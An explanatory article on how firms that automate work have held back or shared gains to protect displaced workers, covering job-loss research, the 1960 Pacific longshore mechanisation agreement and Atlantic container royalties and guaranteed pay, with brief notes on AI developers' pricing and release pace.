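# Restraint by automators to protect displaced workers, from the docks to AI

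## What it means for an automator to hold back

An automator is a firm that decides whether, how fast and on what terms a machine or computer program will do work that people now do for pay. It may be a developer, which makes and sells the technology, or a deployer, which uses it in place of labour. A software company that sells a customer-service program is a developer, and a bank that replaces its call centre with the program is a deployer. An automator shows restraint when it takes a slower or less profitable course than it could so that the workers it displaces lose less. Firms in several industries have done this since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly under agreements with unions, and artificial intelligence has revived the question of restraint.

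An automator can hold back in three ways. It can delay, by installing the technology in stages or by promising that nobody now on the payroll will lose a job to it. It can keep the price of the technology high, so that fewer customers find it cheaper than their staff. Or it can go ahead and share the gains with the workers who lose out, through a fund, guaranteed pay or a charge on each unit the machine handles. Dock employers on the US Pacific coast relied mainly on sharing in 1960, when they paid into a fund for longshoremen in return for the freedom to mechanise.

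Delaying a product and charging a high price for it are closely related forms of restraint. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) model a developer with a monopoly over an AI that can replicate human skills. The developer chooses how much AI output to supply, and that choice sets the price, so a slow rollout and a high price are the same decision. The cost of restraint depends on who exercises it. A deployer that waits gives up savings every month, whereas a developer with little competition would have charged well above its costs anyway.

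The definition excludes three related things. Workers who strike against a machine or smash it are resisting the automator, though their resistance may be the reason it later holds back. A legislature that bans a technology takes the decision away from the firm. Under taxes and transfers, the firm can automate as it likes, and the state compensates workers afterwards. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) analyses such a scheme, in which the state taxes workers whose wages rise because AI complements their work and compensates those whose wages fall. With a monopoly developer, the tax can leave every worker at least as well off only if the productivity of AI grows proportionally faster than the ratio of the developer's price to its unit cost. The scheme's success therefore depends partly on how the automator sets its price.

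### What losing a job costs

Displaced workers need protection because they cannot count on finding another job at the same pay, as economists have known for a generation. The research began with *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which matched earnings histories to employers' records for a 5 percent sample of workers in Pennsylvania. It found that long-serving employees who left distressed firms in the early and mid-1980s suffered long-term earnings losses averaging 25 percent a year.

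Later work has better data and mostly finds smaller average earnings losses. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, applied the same method to records from seven European countries. They studied about 647,000 workers aged 50 or under, each with at least three years' service, who lost their jobs when an establishment of 50 or more people shed at least 30 percent of its staff. They paired each one with a similar worker who kept a job that year. Five years later, the displaced workers' earnings were down about 10 percent in Denmark and Sweden and about 30 percent in Italy, Spain and Portugal, largely because many of the southern workers never went back to work. The choice of comparison group matters, since requiring those workers to stay with one employer throughout, as Jacobson and colleagues did, can double the estimated loss.

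In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, Athey, Simon and colleagues (2023) followed about 180,000 Swedish workers from 21,000 workplaces that closed between 1997 and 2014. They matched each worker to three others whose workplaces survived. Earnings fell 24 percent in the first year and were still 8 percent down after ten years. The 10 percent of workers with the largest predicted losses lost almost half their earnings in the first year, two and a half times the median loss. Losses were larger for older workers at every level of schooling and for less educated workers at every age.

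The average loss from displacement describes few workers. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, studied West German firm closures from 2000 to 2005 and found that the most common loss over five years was three months' pay. About a quarter of the workers came out ahead, while a minority with catastrophic losses raised the average. Workers of similar age in the same role at the same firm often fared differently, so an employer cannot easily tell in advance who will need help. A flat severance cheque therefore overpays most people and falls far short for a few. An income guarantee, which promises pay for a set number of hours whether or not there is work, is worth most to the people who would have fared worst after losing their jobs.

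Automation is only one of many causes of closures and mass layoffs, and the evidence on technology itself is thinner, with estimates that vary widely. Two Goldman Sachs economists, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, used surveys of more than 20,000 Americans to follow people who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking. Over the next ten years, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers (reported in Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*). One likely reason is that their old skills lose value everywhere at once. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska 2023) attributes 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change, which raises the skills that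 new jobs in the old occupation require and pushes workers who lack them into worse-paid work.

Studies that count everyone exposed, including those who keep their jobs, report much lower figures. In *What happens to workers at firms that automate*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) estimate that existing staff at Dutch firms that automated lost 9 percent of one year's earnings, spread over five years. The case for restraint therefore rests on the large losses of a minority and does not require automation to impoverish everyone it affects.

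Conditions have lately worsened for people in the United States who lose a job for any reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025. Two thirds had work again by January 2026. Among those who went from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned as much as before, down from 62 percent in the survey two years earlier.

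### Rent, and why both sides can gain

Part of what a displaced worker loses is rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a worker or a firm in the market. Athey and colleagues split a worker's pay into what the worker could get elsewhere and a share of the surplus that exists only in the present job. The worker loses that share when the job ends. Workers displaced in Ohio between 2002 and 2008 saw their long-run earnings fall by 22 percent. In *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses*, Moore and Scott-Clayton (2025) attribute a quarter of that loss to a pay premium the old employer had paid. For workers laid off from manufacturing firms, the premium explains half of their loss.

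Suppose a bottling plant employs 100 people at $60,000 a year. Each could earn $45,000 elsewhere, so each receives a rent of $15,000. A new machine can do the work of 40 of them and costs $1 million a year to own and run. The plant would save $2.4 million in wages, or $1.4 million after paying for the machine, while the 40 workers would together lose $600,000 a year in rent. The two sides could therefore bargain over a yearly payment to the workers, and any amount between $600,000 and $1.4 million would leave both better off than if the plant didn't use the machine. At $1 million, each displaced worker would be $10,000 a year better off and the plant would keep $400,000.

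If the machine costs $2 million, the plant still saves $400,000 a year by installing it, but the workers lose $600,000, so the plant can't compensate them fully and come out ahead. The machine now costs more than the $1.8 million that the 40 workers could earn elsewhere, which is a rough measure of what their labour is worth to the rest of the economy. The owners would profit only by ending the workers' rent, the $600,000 they earn above what other jobs would pay. A union strong enough to demand full compensation would block this machine but accept the cheaper one.

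Time out of work makes the deal harder to arrange. Suppose each of the 40 workers spends six months unemployed, without benefits, before finding the $45,000 job. Together they lose $1.5 million in the first year, slightly more than the cheaper machine saves. Over five years they lose $3.9 million and the plant saves $7 million, so a bargain is still possible, but the workers' losses come sooner than the firm's gains. Someone has to finance the gap, and the workers have to trust that the later payments will arrive.

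The 100 people on the payroll are incumbents, meaning they hold the jobs when the technology arrives. Outsiders also have a stake but usually have no say in the negotiations. They include the casual workers the plant takes on each summer, the school-leaver it would have hired in three years, and the staff of a rival plant that loses orders once this one cuts its costs. A settlement can fully compensate every incumbent and still leave these outsiders worse off.

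### How much attrition can absorb

The gentlest way to shrink a workforce is attrition, which means not replacing workers who quit, retire or die. If 5 percent leave each year and the firm hires nobody, the share remaining after *t* years is 0.95 to the power *t*, or about 90 percent after two years and 60 percent after ten. The workforce halves in about 13.5 years. Halving takes under seven years if 10 percent leave each year and nearly 23 if 3 percent do.

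The bottling plant plans to cut its workforce from 100 to 60. With attrition of 5 percent a year, it gets there in ten years without dismissing anyone. If the machine arrives complete in two years, only about 10 people will have left by then, and the plant must lay off the other 30 or pay them for work it no longer needs. Attrition alone is therefore enough only when the technology arrives slowly. Attrition is also lower when workers earn more than they could elsewhere, and lower still when they have been promised lifetime employment, because they have less reason to quit.

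Swedish evidence suggests that workers lose less when their occupation shrinks slowly. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) compared people who in 1985 worked in occupations that later shrank substantially with similar workers in other occupations. Those in the shrinking occupations earned only 2 to 5 percent less through 2013, though those who had started in the bottom third of their occupation's pay scale lost 8 to 11 percent. Employers could often manage the decline through retirements and reduced hiring, and workers could change jobs without a spell of unemployment. Sweden's retraining programmes may also have helped, although the same economists found similarly modest, if less precisely estimated, losses in the United States.

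Estimates of what happens when the same change comes faster have so far come only from models. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) fixes the amount of work that will eventually be automated and varies only the speed. Displaced workers queue for a retraining system with limited capacity, and some give up and leave the labour force permanently. That share is 8 percent when adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, and 26 percent when it takes 4.4 years. Peak displacement rises in proportion to speed, from 2.6 percent of the workforce a year on the slow path to about 8.7 percent on the fast one. A firm that followed these paths, lost 5 percent of its staff a year to ordinary turnover and could move people freely between jobs would avoid layoffs at the 2.6 percent peak but not at the 8.7 percent peak.

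These results come from a calibrated model, and the exit shares shift with the retraining capacity it assumes, but the mechanism is more robust than the numbers. Each displaced worker lengthens the queue for the others. Levy Yeyati puts the cost of this at 1.29 years of average earnings at the peak of the slow transition. No single firm pays that cost, so a firm can profit by automating sooner than is good for workers and firms taken together.

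### Why the motive matters

Automators hold back for three reasons, and how long they do so depends on the reason. The first is a bargain, in which the workers have something the firm wants, such as their consent to drop work rules, the agreed or customary limits on how work is done. If the bottling workers can keep the machine idle for a year, their consent is worth up to $1.4 million to the plant, and they can trade it for contractual payments that a court will enforce. The bargain weakens once the machine is running and 40 people have gone, because the remaining 60 have less to withhold when the contract comes up for renewal.

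Voluntary restraint depends on what the firm's owners and managers care about. It can begin without a union and extend to outsiders whom no union represents. But it can end when the chief executive changes or the firm has a bad year, and a rival without the same scruples can undercut the firm. Firms that hold back under threat are trying to avoid something worse, such as a strike, a law or public anger, and they tend to keep holding back as long as the danger looks real.

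It can be hard to tell from outside whether a firm holds back out of fairness or fear. Lehr and Restrepo model an AI developer whose objective includes a penalty for every percentage point by which AI pushes a worker's wages below their old level. They suggest that the firm may think such losses unfair or may want to avoid discontent. The equations and the price the firm charges at first are the same either way. The motive matters once the public stops paying attention, because a firm that only feared discontent then has no further reason to hold back. According to Lehr and Restrepo, OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have released more advanced models conservatively, partly to give the labour market time to adjust. Outsiders can't tell the motive from such statements, which also give displaced workers no claim they could enforce if the policy changed.

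## The Pacific dock agreement of 1960

Longshoremen, who load and unload ships, secured their employers' restraint on the US Pacific coast through a written contract that an arbitrator could enforce. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement on 18 October 1960 with the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargained for the shipping lines and the stevedoring firms that handled their cargo. The union gave up work rules that kept more men on each job than the employers wanted, and the employers promised $29 million to the men already on the register.

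Most of the rules dated from the 1930s, when the longshoremen won control of the hiring halls that sent men to each ship. By the late 1950s the coast had the highest dock costs in the country, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971). Trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo away from ships, and union leaders feared that the government might step in. In 1957, as Keesling (1979) recounts in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, the leaders decided informally to let employers "buy out the property rights" the men held in their rules.

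The 1960 agreement followed a trial version in 1959. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes a contract that year under which employers put $1.5 million into a fund and could bring in machines but not yet cut gang sizes. Employers also agreed to keep the fully registered workforce at its 1958 level, less attrition. The union and employers spent the next year arguing over what the employers were buying and at what price.

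### The rules the union gave up

A sling load is the bundle of cargo that a winch lifts into or out of a ship at one time. Since 1937 the union had limited each load to 2,100 pounds. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) kept that limit only where longshoremen built the load and the method, conditions and number of men had not changed since the original deal. For all other loads, the employer set the weight within "safe and practical limits".

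The union also gave up multiple handling. Previously, cargo that reached the pier on a pallet had to be unloaded onto the dock and put on another pallet before a winch could lift it aboard. Now it could go straight from truck to ship. Employers no longer had to order sorting or load building on the dock, but if they did, they had to give the work to longshoremen.

Gangs shrank most where machines did the lifting. By custom, a gang had eight men in the hold, with four resting while the other four worked. The agreement set a new minimum of four men in the hold, plus a winch driver, a hatch tender, two men to handle the slings and, in some ports, a gang boss. If men still had to move the cargo by hand, the employer added two to unload or four to load. A ship loaded by hand therefore still had eight men in the hold, but the agreement no longer approved their custom of working in turns.

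In return for this flexibility, employers had to avoid speed-up, which the memorandum defined as "an onerous workload on the individual worker". The definition excluded any rise in output that came from machinery, better organisation or the end of old restrictions. Employers could therefore use half as many men to move the same cargo without breaching the agreement, as long as no man's work became too heavy. A longshoreman who thought his work was too heavy could file a grievance, but he had to keep working while it was pending unless health or safety was genuinely at stake. If the two sides disagreed about the crew size for a new method, the employer's number applied until an arbitrator ruled.

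### What the fund promised

Employers agreed to add $5 million a year for five and a half years to the $1.5 million already in the fund. The yearly payment was about 5 percent of the $98 million they spent on longshore labour in 1960. Roughly $3 million a year was for retirement, death and disability benefits, and $2 million for an income guarantee. A man who qualified could retire with up to $7,920 on top of his pension, paid at once or over 36 months. If work ran short, the employers and the union could together order early retirement at $320 a month until age 65.

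The income guarantee covered 35 hours' pay a week, and the settlement separately prohibited layoffs caused by automation. The guarantee applied only when new machines or methods had cut the available work, not when hours fell because trade was slack. In a year with both slack trade and new machines, it would have been hard to tell which had cost the men their hours, and the negotiators left the details for later.

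Only "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, "minus attrition", could claim benefits. The list of beneficiaries could therefore only get shorter, and a man who joined the register in 1962 was not on it.

The employers' bill was also capped, so the men carried the risk that machines would arrive faster than expected. If the yearly payments did not cover the guarantees and benefits in full, every guarantee and benefit shrank in proportion. The cap was low. At an illustrative $3 an hour, $2 million would have paid for about 670,000 hours, or little more than one hour a week for each of 10,000 men. Savings from good years would have covered more hours, but a sudden collapse in work would have used up the money quickly.

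The employers could also withhold up to $13,650, about one day's share of $5 million a year, for each day that any local branch struck in breach of the agreement or defied an arbitrator's ruling under it. They never had to make up the money later. Because the fund served the whole coast, a wildcat strike in Portland could reduce benefits for longshoremen in San Diego, which gave the rest of the union a reason to discourage it. The union could not renegotiate the payments before July 1966 because the annual contract reviews excluded mechanisation until then.

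### The first contract in practice

The economist Paul Hartman examined the results in *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969). According to Keesling, Hartman estimated that productivity was about 20 percent above its 1960 level by 1963 and about 32 percent above it by 1964, and gave most of the credit to the end of restrictive rules and practices. The association's simpler count of tons per hour, which cannot allow for changes in the mix of cargo, rose by 15 and 24 percent over the same periods. Keesling's compilation of those figures runs to 1977:

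| | 1960 | 1963 | 1966 | 1970 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked (millions) | 23.8 | 22.5 | 26.7 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour (1960 = 100) | 100 | 115 | 140 | 240 | 561 |
| Labour cost per hour (1960 = 100) | 100 | 118 | 143 | 168 | 376 |
| Labour cost per ton (1960 = 100) | 100 | 102 | 102 | 70 | 67 |

Estimates of what employers saved over the first contract vary. Max Kossoris, in the *Monthly Labor Review* in 1966, put their net gain at $120 million. Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, gives about $200 million without showing how he reached it. A rough calculation from the figures behind the table shows that employers would have paid about $130 million more for labour between 1961 and the middle of 1966 if the men had still moved cargo at the 1960 rate. Subtracting the cost of the fund leaves about $100 million. This estimate assumes that the agreement caused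 every gain in productivity, but it leaves out what shipowners saved from fewer days in port. Kossoris's figure looks reasonable, and it is about four times what the fund cost.

Nobody drew on the guarantee. Average hours stayed above 35 a week throughout the contract because trade grew quickly, partly due to shipments for the war in Vietnam in the later years. Longshoremen moved 40 percent more cargo an hour in 1966 than in 1960, yet they worked 12 percent more hours. By mid-1966 the unused money had grown to about $13 million, and the fund paid $1,223 to each eligible man.

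In those years the men complained of heavier work with few machines to help. They called the bigger sling loads "Bridges loads" and wrote the phrase on warehouse walls. In *B Men and Automation*, Weir (1967), a fierce critic of Bridges, cites a union bulletin as evidence that the accident rate rose 20 percent during the first year of the contract. Employers had little reason to buy forklifts while they could get more work out of a gang by ordering larger loads.

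So the union began to demand mechanisation. "We intend to push to make the addition of machines compulsory," Bridges told the employers in 1963. The shipping lines hesitated to spend the money, and the union filed grievances. In June 1965 an arbitrator ordered the employers to provide more forklifts and winches. Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023) retells this episode from Marc Levinson's history of the shipping container. Restraint in this case meant making employers install machines sooner than they wanted to, because otherwise the men had to do the heavy work by hand.

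### The men outside the fund

Just before the 1960 agreement, the union and the employers created a second class of registered longshoremen, the "B" men. They worked regularly and paid union dues but had no vote in the union. They chose jobs only after the fully registered "A" men, which usually left them the heavy work in the hold. Casuals, whom employers hired by the day, took the remaining jobs. Employers raised the fund's money through a charge on tonnage, so B men and casuals helped earn it by moving cargo, but neither group could claim from it.

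In 1963, Weir writes, the union and the employers expelled 82 B men from the San Francisco waterfront after secret trials in which the men never learned the charges. More than 80 percent of them were Black. Weir argues that B men suited the employers because job actions had traditionally started in the hold, where B men now worked and could lose their places for a small infraction. His account is partisan, but the memorandum does exclude B men, since it names only fully registered men as beneficiaries.

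Longshoremen in Hawaii had separate contracts and fared worse still. In the 1970s, a man from the port of Hilo told Weir that sugar had once taken seven days to load in 125-pound sacks, and later took eleven hours in bulk. The number of longshoremen at the port had fallen from 370 to 35. The first men to leave, in 1958, received $850 each to move their families to the mainland. Weir reports this in *Effects of automation in the lives of longshoremen*, an essay republished in 2012.

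### The renewal of 1966 and the strike of 1971

In 1966 the two sides renewed the agreement for five years, with $34.5 million for the fund. The payment at retirement rose to $13,000 for men with 25 years' service. To get older men to leave promptly, the contract cut this payment by $83.33 for every month they stayed after qualifying, up to a total of $3,000. Employers won smaller crews and, under clause 9.43, the right to hire "steady men", skilled workers who reported to one company every day without going through the hiring hall.

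The union also asked to drop the pay guarantee, since nobody had needed it. The guarantee lapsed just before containers became common. West Coast ports handled 494,000 tons of containers in 1960 and 8.7 million in 1970. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, quoting a book by Otto Hagel and Louis Goldblatt, reports that containers cut the longshore work on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850. Total hours fell by a quarter between 1966 and 1970. Union leaders later admitted that they had underestimated how quickly containers would spread.

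Support had already fallen by the second agreement. About two thirds of voters had approved the first, but 42 percent opposed the second, which lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle. It passed in San Francisco, where pensioners could vote. Younger members called it an "old man's contract". Steady men, who had permanent places at a crane and no longer had to take their turn at the hall, caused particular anger. FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* explains that the hall had always sent out first whoever had worked least.

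The agreement had not foreseen that workers could pack and unpack containers miles from the water, in warehouses where the rival Teamsters union had members. In 1969 the ILWU won a contract supplement meant to bring this work back to the docks, but it exempted containers packed at the factory, which were the great majority.

On 1 July 1971 about 15,000 longshoremen walked out. They wanted a full week's work or pay, and control of container packing. A court injunction sent them back in October, and the strike resumed in January 1972. By then the two sides had agreed that employers would pay a tax on containers packed by other workers, but employers wanted to spend the proceeds on the pay guarantee, while the union wanted further benefits on top of the guarantee. They settled in February, after the strike had closed the ports for a total of 134 days.

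The settlement brought back the guarantee in a broader form, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969 — July 1975* (1974). Eligible A men would receive 36 hours' pay a week and, for the first time, B men would receive 18. Employers again capped their liability, now at $5.2 million a year. The tax was $1 per long ton (2,240 pounds) on containers that non-ILWU labour packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port, with some exceptions. It went first towards the cost of the guarantee, as the employers had wanted.

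The tax was modelled on a similar container charge that dockers had on the Atlantic coast, but it was short-lived. Freight forwarders who employed Teamsters complained to the National Labor Relations Board that it was an illegal attempt to stop shipping lines from using their services. On 16 May 1972, a day after the union and employers announced that the settlement was in force, a federal judge ruled against the tax and the clauses that reserved port-zone packing for the ILWU and barred employers from subcontracting it. In June another ruling struck down the older container rules that the two sides had tried to restore in their place. The Port of Seattle had meanwhile sued separately under competition law.

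The guarantee continued after the tax ended. A new contract in 1973 allowed the registered workforce to shrink only by attrition, unless both sides agreed that circumstances were unusual. Employers put $6 million a year into the guarantee and released it in weekly portions. If claims exceeded a week's portion, everyone's payment was reduced, and any surplus at the end of 13 weeks made up the difference. Any money still left could raise the B men's guarantee to 24 hours.

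### Whether the union sold too cheaply

Critics of the agreement object that the employers saved several times the size of the fund. They also object to selling the rules at all. The writer Eric Hoffer, who was then a longshoreman, said that "this generation has no right to give away, or sell for money, conditions" that an earlier one had won. Weir adds that the union sold early. Cargo handled piece by piece provided most of the jobs until 1969, and the men who moved it could stop the docks. Travis Johnston, in the *Journal of Labor and Society*, argues that younger men never received their "share of the machine" and that even the long strike did not settle who controlled mechanisation.

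Defenders ask what else the union could have got. Lincoln Fairley, its research director until 1967, pointed out that by the late 1970s membership had fallen but nobody had been laid off. Average earnings of A men rose from $8,626 in 1970 to $16,410 in 1977, faster than prices, though they worked somewhat fewer hours. The number of registered dockers fell by 10 percent between 1960 and 1970, compared with 35 percent on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, where dockers resisted the new methods for longer. The union replied to the novelist Harvey Swados in *The West Coast Longshore Contract*, published in Dissent, and accused him of listing the plan's faults without its benefits. Even Weir concedes that opponents in 1961 had no alternative proposal.

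The costs in the table suggest that the two contracts should be judged differently. In 1966 the employers' labour cost per ton of cargo was slightly higher than in 1960, because higher pay had absorbed the whole gain in productivity. The A men had lost no hours. Some of the rise in pay would have come anyway, and it didn't make the work any lighter. But $29 million was a defensible price for the men on the list to accept for giving up rules that were losing cargo to the railways.

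The second contract gave employers much more for their money. Labour cost per ton fell by nearly a third between 1966 and 1970, while the employers' payment stayed at $6.9 million a year no matter how much cargo they moved. Their payment per ton fell from about 27 cents in 1961 to about 17 cents in 1970. A charge that rose with container traffic, or keeping the guarantee, would have paid the men more just as their hours were disappearing. The union's most costly mistake was probably giving up the guarantee in 1966 because the previous five years had been good.

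### What made the bargain possible

Ships had to use the docks, and one contract covered the whole coast from the Canadian border to San Diego, so an employer who paid into the fund did not have to worry that a competitor in the next port was avoiding it. The association's members are still the only firms that load and unload international cargo in California, Oregon and Washington, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Crawford Compensation Study* (2022). But the burden was uneven, and smaller stevedoring firms complained that the plan cost too much and that they couldn't match the larger companies' spending on equipment.

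The two sides also controlled who could join the register, so they could let it shrink as men retired. Many were close to retirement. Weir puts the average age of A men in San Francisco above 55 in 1966. Attrition was quick in a workforce that old, especially with $13,000 due at retirement. An open register would have let new men dilute the guarantee whenever dock work looked attractive. B men and casuals bore the burden of this arrangement, since they covered the extra work without a claim on the fund.

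As trade grew, tonnage rose by more than half between 1960 and 1966, so a guarantee that could have paid for an hour or so a week was never needed. Containers then weakened the union's position by moving some of the work inland, where the union did not control the labour supply, and the courts stopped it from taxing that work.

### Automated terminals

Later contracts have followed the 1960 pattern, in which employers get the technology and registered workers get security. In 2002 the union accepted new computer systems in a six-year deal. The deal guaranteed the clerks whose work was most exposed work on the docks until they retired, and it raised pensions by almost 60 percent, as Labor Notes reported in *Longshore Union Calls It a Win*.

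The next contract, in 2008, let employers automate whole terminals in return for what the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* calls "substantial benefits". The union accepts that robotic terminals necessarily displace "traditional longshore work and workers", and its members get the job of maintaining and repairing the machines instead. Eligible registered workers who cannot find full-time work, including those whose jobs technology has affected, can draw a guaranteed weekly income. FreightWaves' *Automated terminals remain deep-seated fear for ILWU* describes a more limited right to automate under the contract that ended in 2014, with the terms of each project open to negotiation. Employers say the right is general and that the coast arbitrator has upheld it.

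That reading mattered in 2019, when APM Terminals wanted to automate Pier 400 in Los Angeles. In a letter to the port, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) traced the waterfront's tradition of modernisation back to the 1960 agreement. Automation again helped delay the talks that led to the six-year contract of 2023, which is now in force and keeps both the employers' right to automate and the pay guarantee. Charges on cargo and hours worked still pay for the benefits, according to the association's *2023 PMA Annual Report* (2023).

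Employers argue that automation has been good for longshoremen. They cite a study of the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, co-written by Michael Nacht of the University of California, Berkeley. Paid union hours at the automated terminals there grew more than twice as much between 2015 and 2021 as at the others, and those terminals also handled 44 percent more containers. But a terminal that attracts more cargo needs more hours whether or not it is automated. The comparison does not show how many more hours the same cargo would have required at a conventional terminal, and a pay guarantee is meant to cover that difference.

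The conditions of 1960 hold less firmly now. Cargo on the coast peaked in 2007 and did not exceed that level until 2017. Shippers can send some of it through Canada, Mexico or the Panama Canal, and the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork at the San Pedro Bay Port* (2023) reports that the union, employers and port officials generally agreed that competition for such cargo had increased. The union also has less to bargain with. In 1960 employers needed its consent to change a gang or a sling load. They have held the right to automate since 2008 and now need only keep it at each contract renewal.

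## Container levies and guaranteed pay on the Atlantic and Gulf docks

In late 1958, New York members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the union of dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States, refused to handle containers that other workers had packed away from the pier. Over the next eleven years, the union won a charge on the cargo in those containers, guaranteed annual pay, and the right to pack some of the containers itself. It also kept its work rules longer than the Pacific longshoremen, who sold theirs in 1960. New York employers could not cut the standard 20-man gang until 1966, and by the end of 1967 they had cut it by only three men.

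### From boycott to levy

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972), the boycott ended after the New York Shipping Association, which bargained for the employers, assured an arbitrator that containers would eliminate no jobs before the contract expired. In 1959 the association accepted that regular dockworkers deserved compensation for lost work and offered 25 cents a ton, but it also wanted the freedom to install machines and set gang sizes. The ILA refused. The two sides then agreed to leave gang sizes unchanged and let arbitrators decide the payment.

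In November 1960 the arbitrators imposed a technology levy, a charge on each unit of a technology's use, with the proceeds going to workers' benefits. Employers owed $1 a ton on ships fitted largely for containers, and 35 or 70 cents a ton on ships that carried fewer. The levy applied only if non-ILA workers had packed or unpacked the container away from the pier, so an employer could avoid it by giving ILA members the work. The award is still an appendix to the *Master Contract*, the current agreement between the ILA and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for employers from Maine to Texas.

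The levy of a dollar a ton was too small to stop containerization. Pacific employers then spent roughly $5 a ton on longshore labour, and containers eventually cut the hours needed to work a ship by more than 90 percent. If Atlantic costs were similar, the levy took a little over a fifth of the labour saving and left the rest to pay for new ships and cranes. But unlike the Pacific employers' fixed yearly payment, the total Atlantic employers paid grew with container traffic.

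Employers agreed to a second royalty, as the ILA calls these levies, in 1971 and a third in 1977. The current contract has six charges:

| Charge | Rate per ton | Use |
|---|---|---|
| First and third royalties | $2.00 together | Cash payments to dockworkers |
| Second royalty | $1.00 | Health care |
| Fourth royalty | $1.50 | Health care |
| Fund No. 5 | $0.85 | Local health, vacation and holiday funds that run short |
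| Freight station fund | $0.25 | Subsidy for packing by dockworkers, and training |

Together the royalties come to $5.60 a ton, or $56 for a container holding ten tons. The first royalty is still $1, although consumer prices have risen more than tenfold since 1960. The union has therefore had to win new charges to make up for inflation. Each port pays out the first and third royalties it collects, after expenses.

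The ILA also protected itself against court rulings. If employers cannot legally pay the royalties in their present form, they must raise an equivalent amount through another charge.

### Guaranteed annual pay

Employers still wanted smaller gangs, and in 1964 the union indicated that it might accept them in exchange for a guaranteed wage. The new contract cut the general cargo gang from 20 men to 18 in April 1966 and to 17 in October 1967. In return, New York employers guaranteed each eligible man 1,600 hours' pay a year. Members voted the deal down and went on strike before New York accepted it on 28 January 1965. The guarantee took effect in 1966, the same year the Pacific union let its guarantee lapse.

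To qualify, a man needed at least 700 paid hours in the previous year, or about 13 a week. The fund then topped up his income to the guaranteed level. For example, a New York longshoreman who worked 1,200 hours in 1969-70, when the basic rate was $4.25 an hour and the guarantee had risen to 2,080 hours, would have been 880 hours short. The fund would have paid him $3,740 for those hours, less any holiday pay, vacation pay and unemployment benefit.

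A guarantee like this weakens the incentive to work, and employers tried to limit that effect. A man lost eight guaranteed hours for each day he refused a job or failed to report. Penalties were stricter in Boston, where he lost one day for a first offence, two for a second, and four for the fourth and every later one. How to hire men under the guarantee was one of the last points the two sides settled in the 1968-69 talks.

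Those talks, and a strike that closed the port of New York for about two months, raised the guarantee there to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week all year. Employers elsewhere said they could not afford as much. Philadelphia and Baltimore settled on 1,800 hours, and Hampton Roads in Virginia on 1,600, rising to 1,700. Boston matched New York but excluded anyone hired after 1 October 1968. At the New York rate of $4.60 an hour in 1970-71, employers could owe up to about $9,570 a year to a man for whom they had no work. They also tried to reduce the number of such men by letting New York longshoremen with 20 years' service retire at 55 on $250 a month under the same contract.

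The guarantee lasted for decades. Levinson (2012), in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*, writes that a tax on containers was still financing payments to New York longshoremen in 2005. Under the port's NYSA-ILA agreement for 2004 to 2010, the fund was still running for longshoremen "whose work opportunities were eroded by containerization", and a charge on cargo paid for it along with pensions and other benefits. The port was still collecting a charge under the same name in March 2025, when it cut the rate from $89 to $79 for some containers travelling within 260 miles, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *NYSA-ILA Assessment Agreement*. That charge supports several funds, so its survival does not show that anyone still draws guaranteed pay.

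### The 50-mile rule

As on the Pacific coast, containers also moved packing work inland, to warehouses that combined small shipments from several companies in one container. In the 1969 settlement, the ILA won the right to pack and unpack these mixed containers if they came from or went to places within 50 miles of the port. If anyone else had packed one, dockworkers would empty it at the pier and repack it. Containers that a single manufacturer had filled with its own goods were exempt.

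The rule raised the cost of using containers by bringing back the handling they were meant to avoid. A shipping line owed $1,000 for each container that left the waterfront without the required handling. According to the D.C. Circuit (1982), the federal appeals court in Washington, small shippers in the zone complained of longer delays, higher labour costs, more theft and damage, and losing the services of the specialist firms that combined small loads. The court also accepted that the rule had prevented further job losses among ILA members.

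The rule exempted large manufacturers and anyone more than 50 miles away. The union had earlier rejected an offer that covered only packing inside the port area because it feared that the warehouses would move farther out. Longshoremen in other cities turned down a later version that covered only New York, since freight forwarders could have sent their local cargo through New York instead. The final clause closed that gap between ports, but any radius would still leave an incentive to pack containers just outside it.

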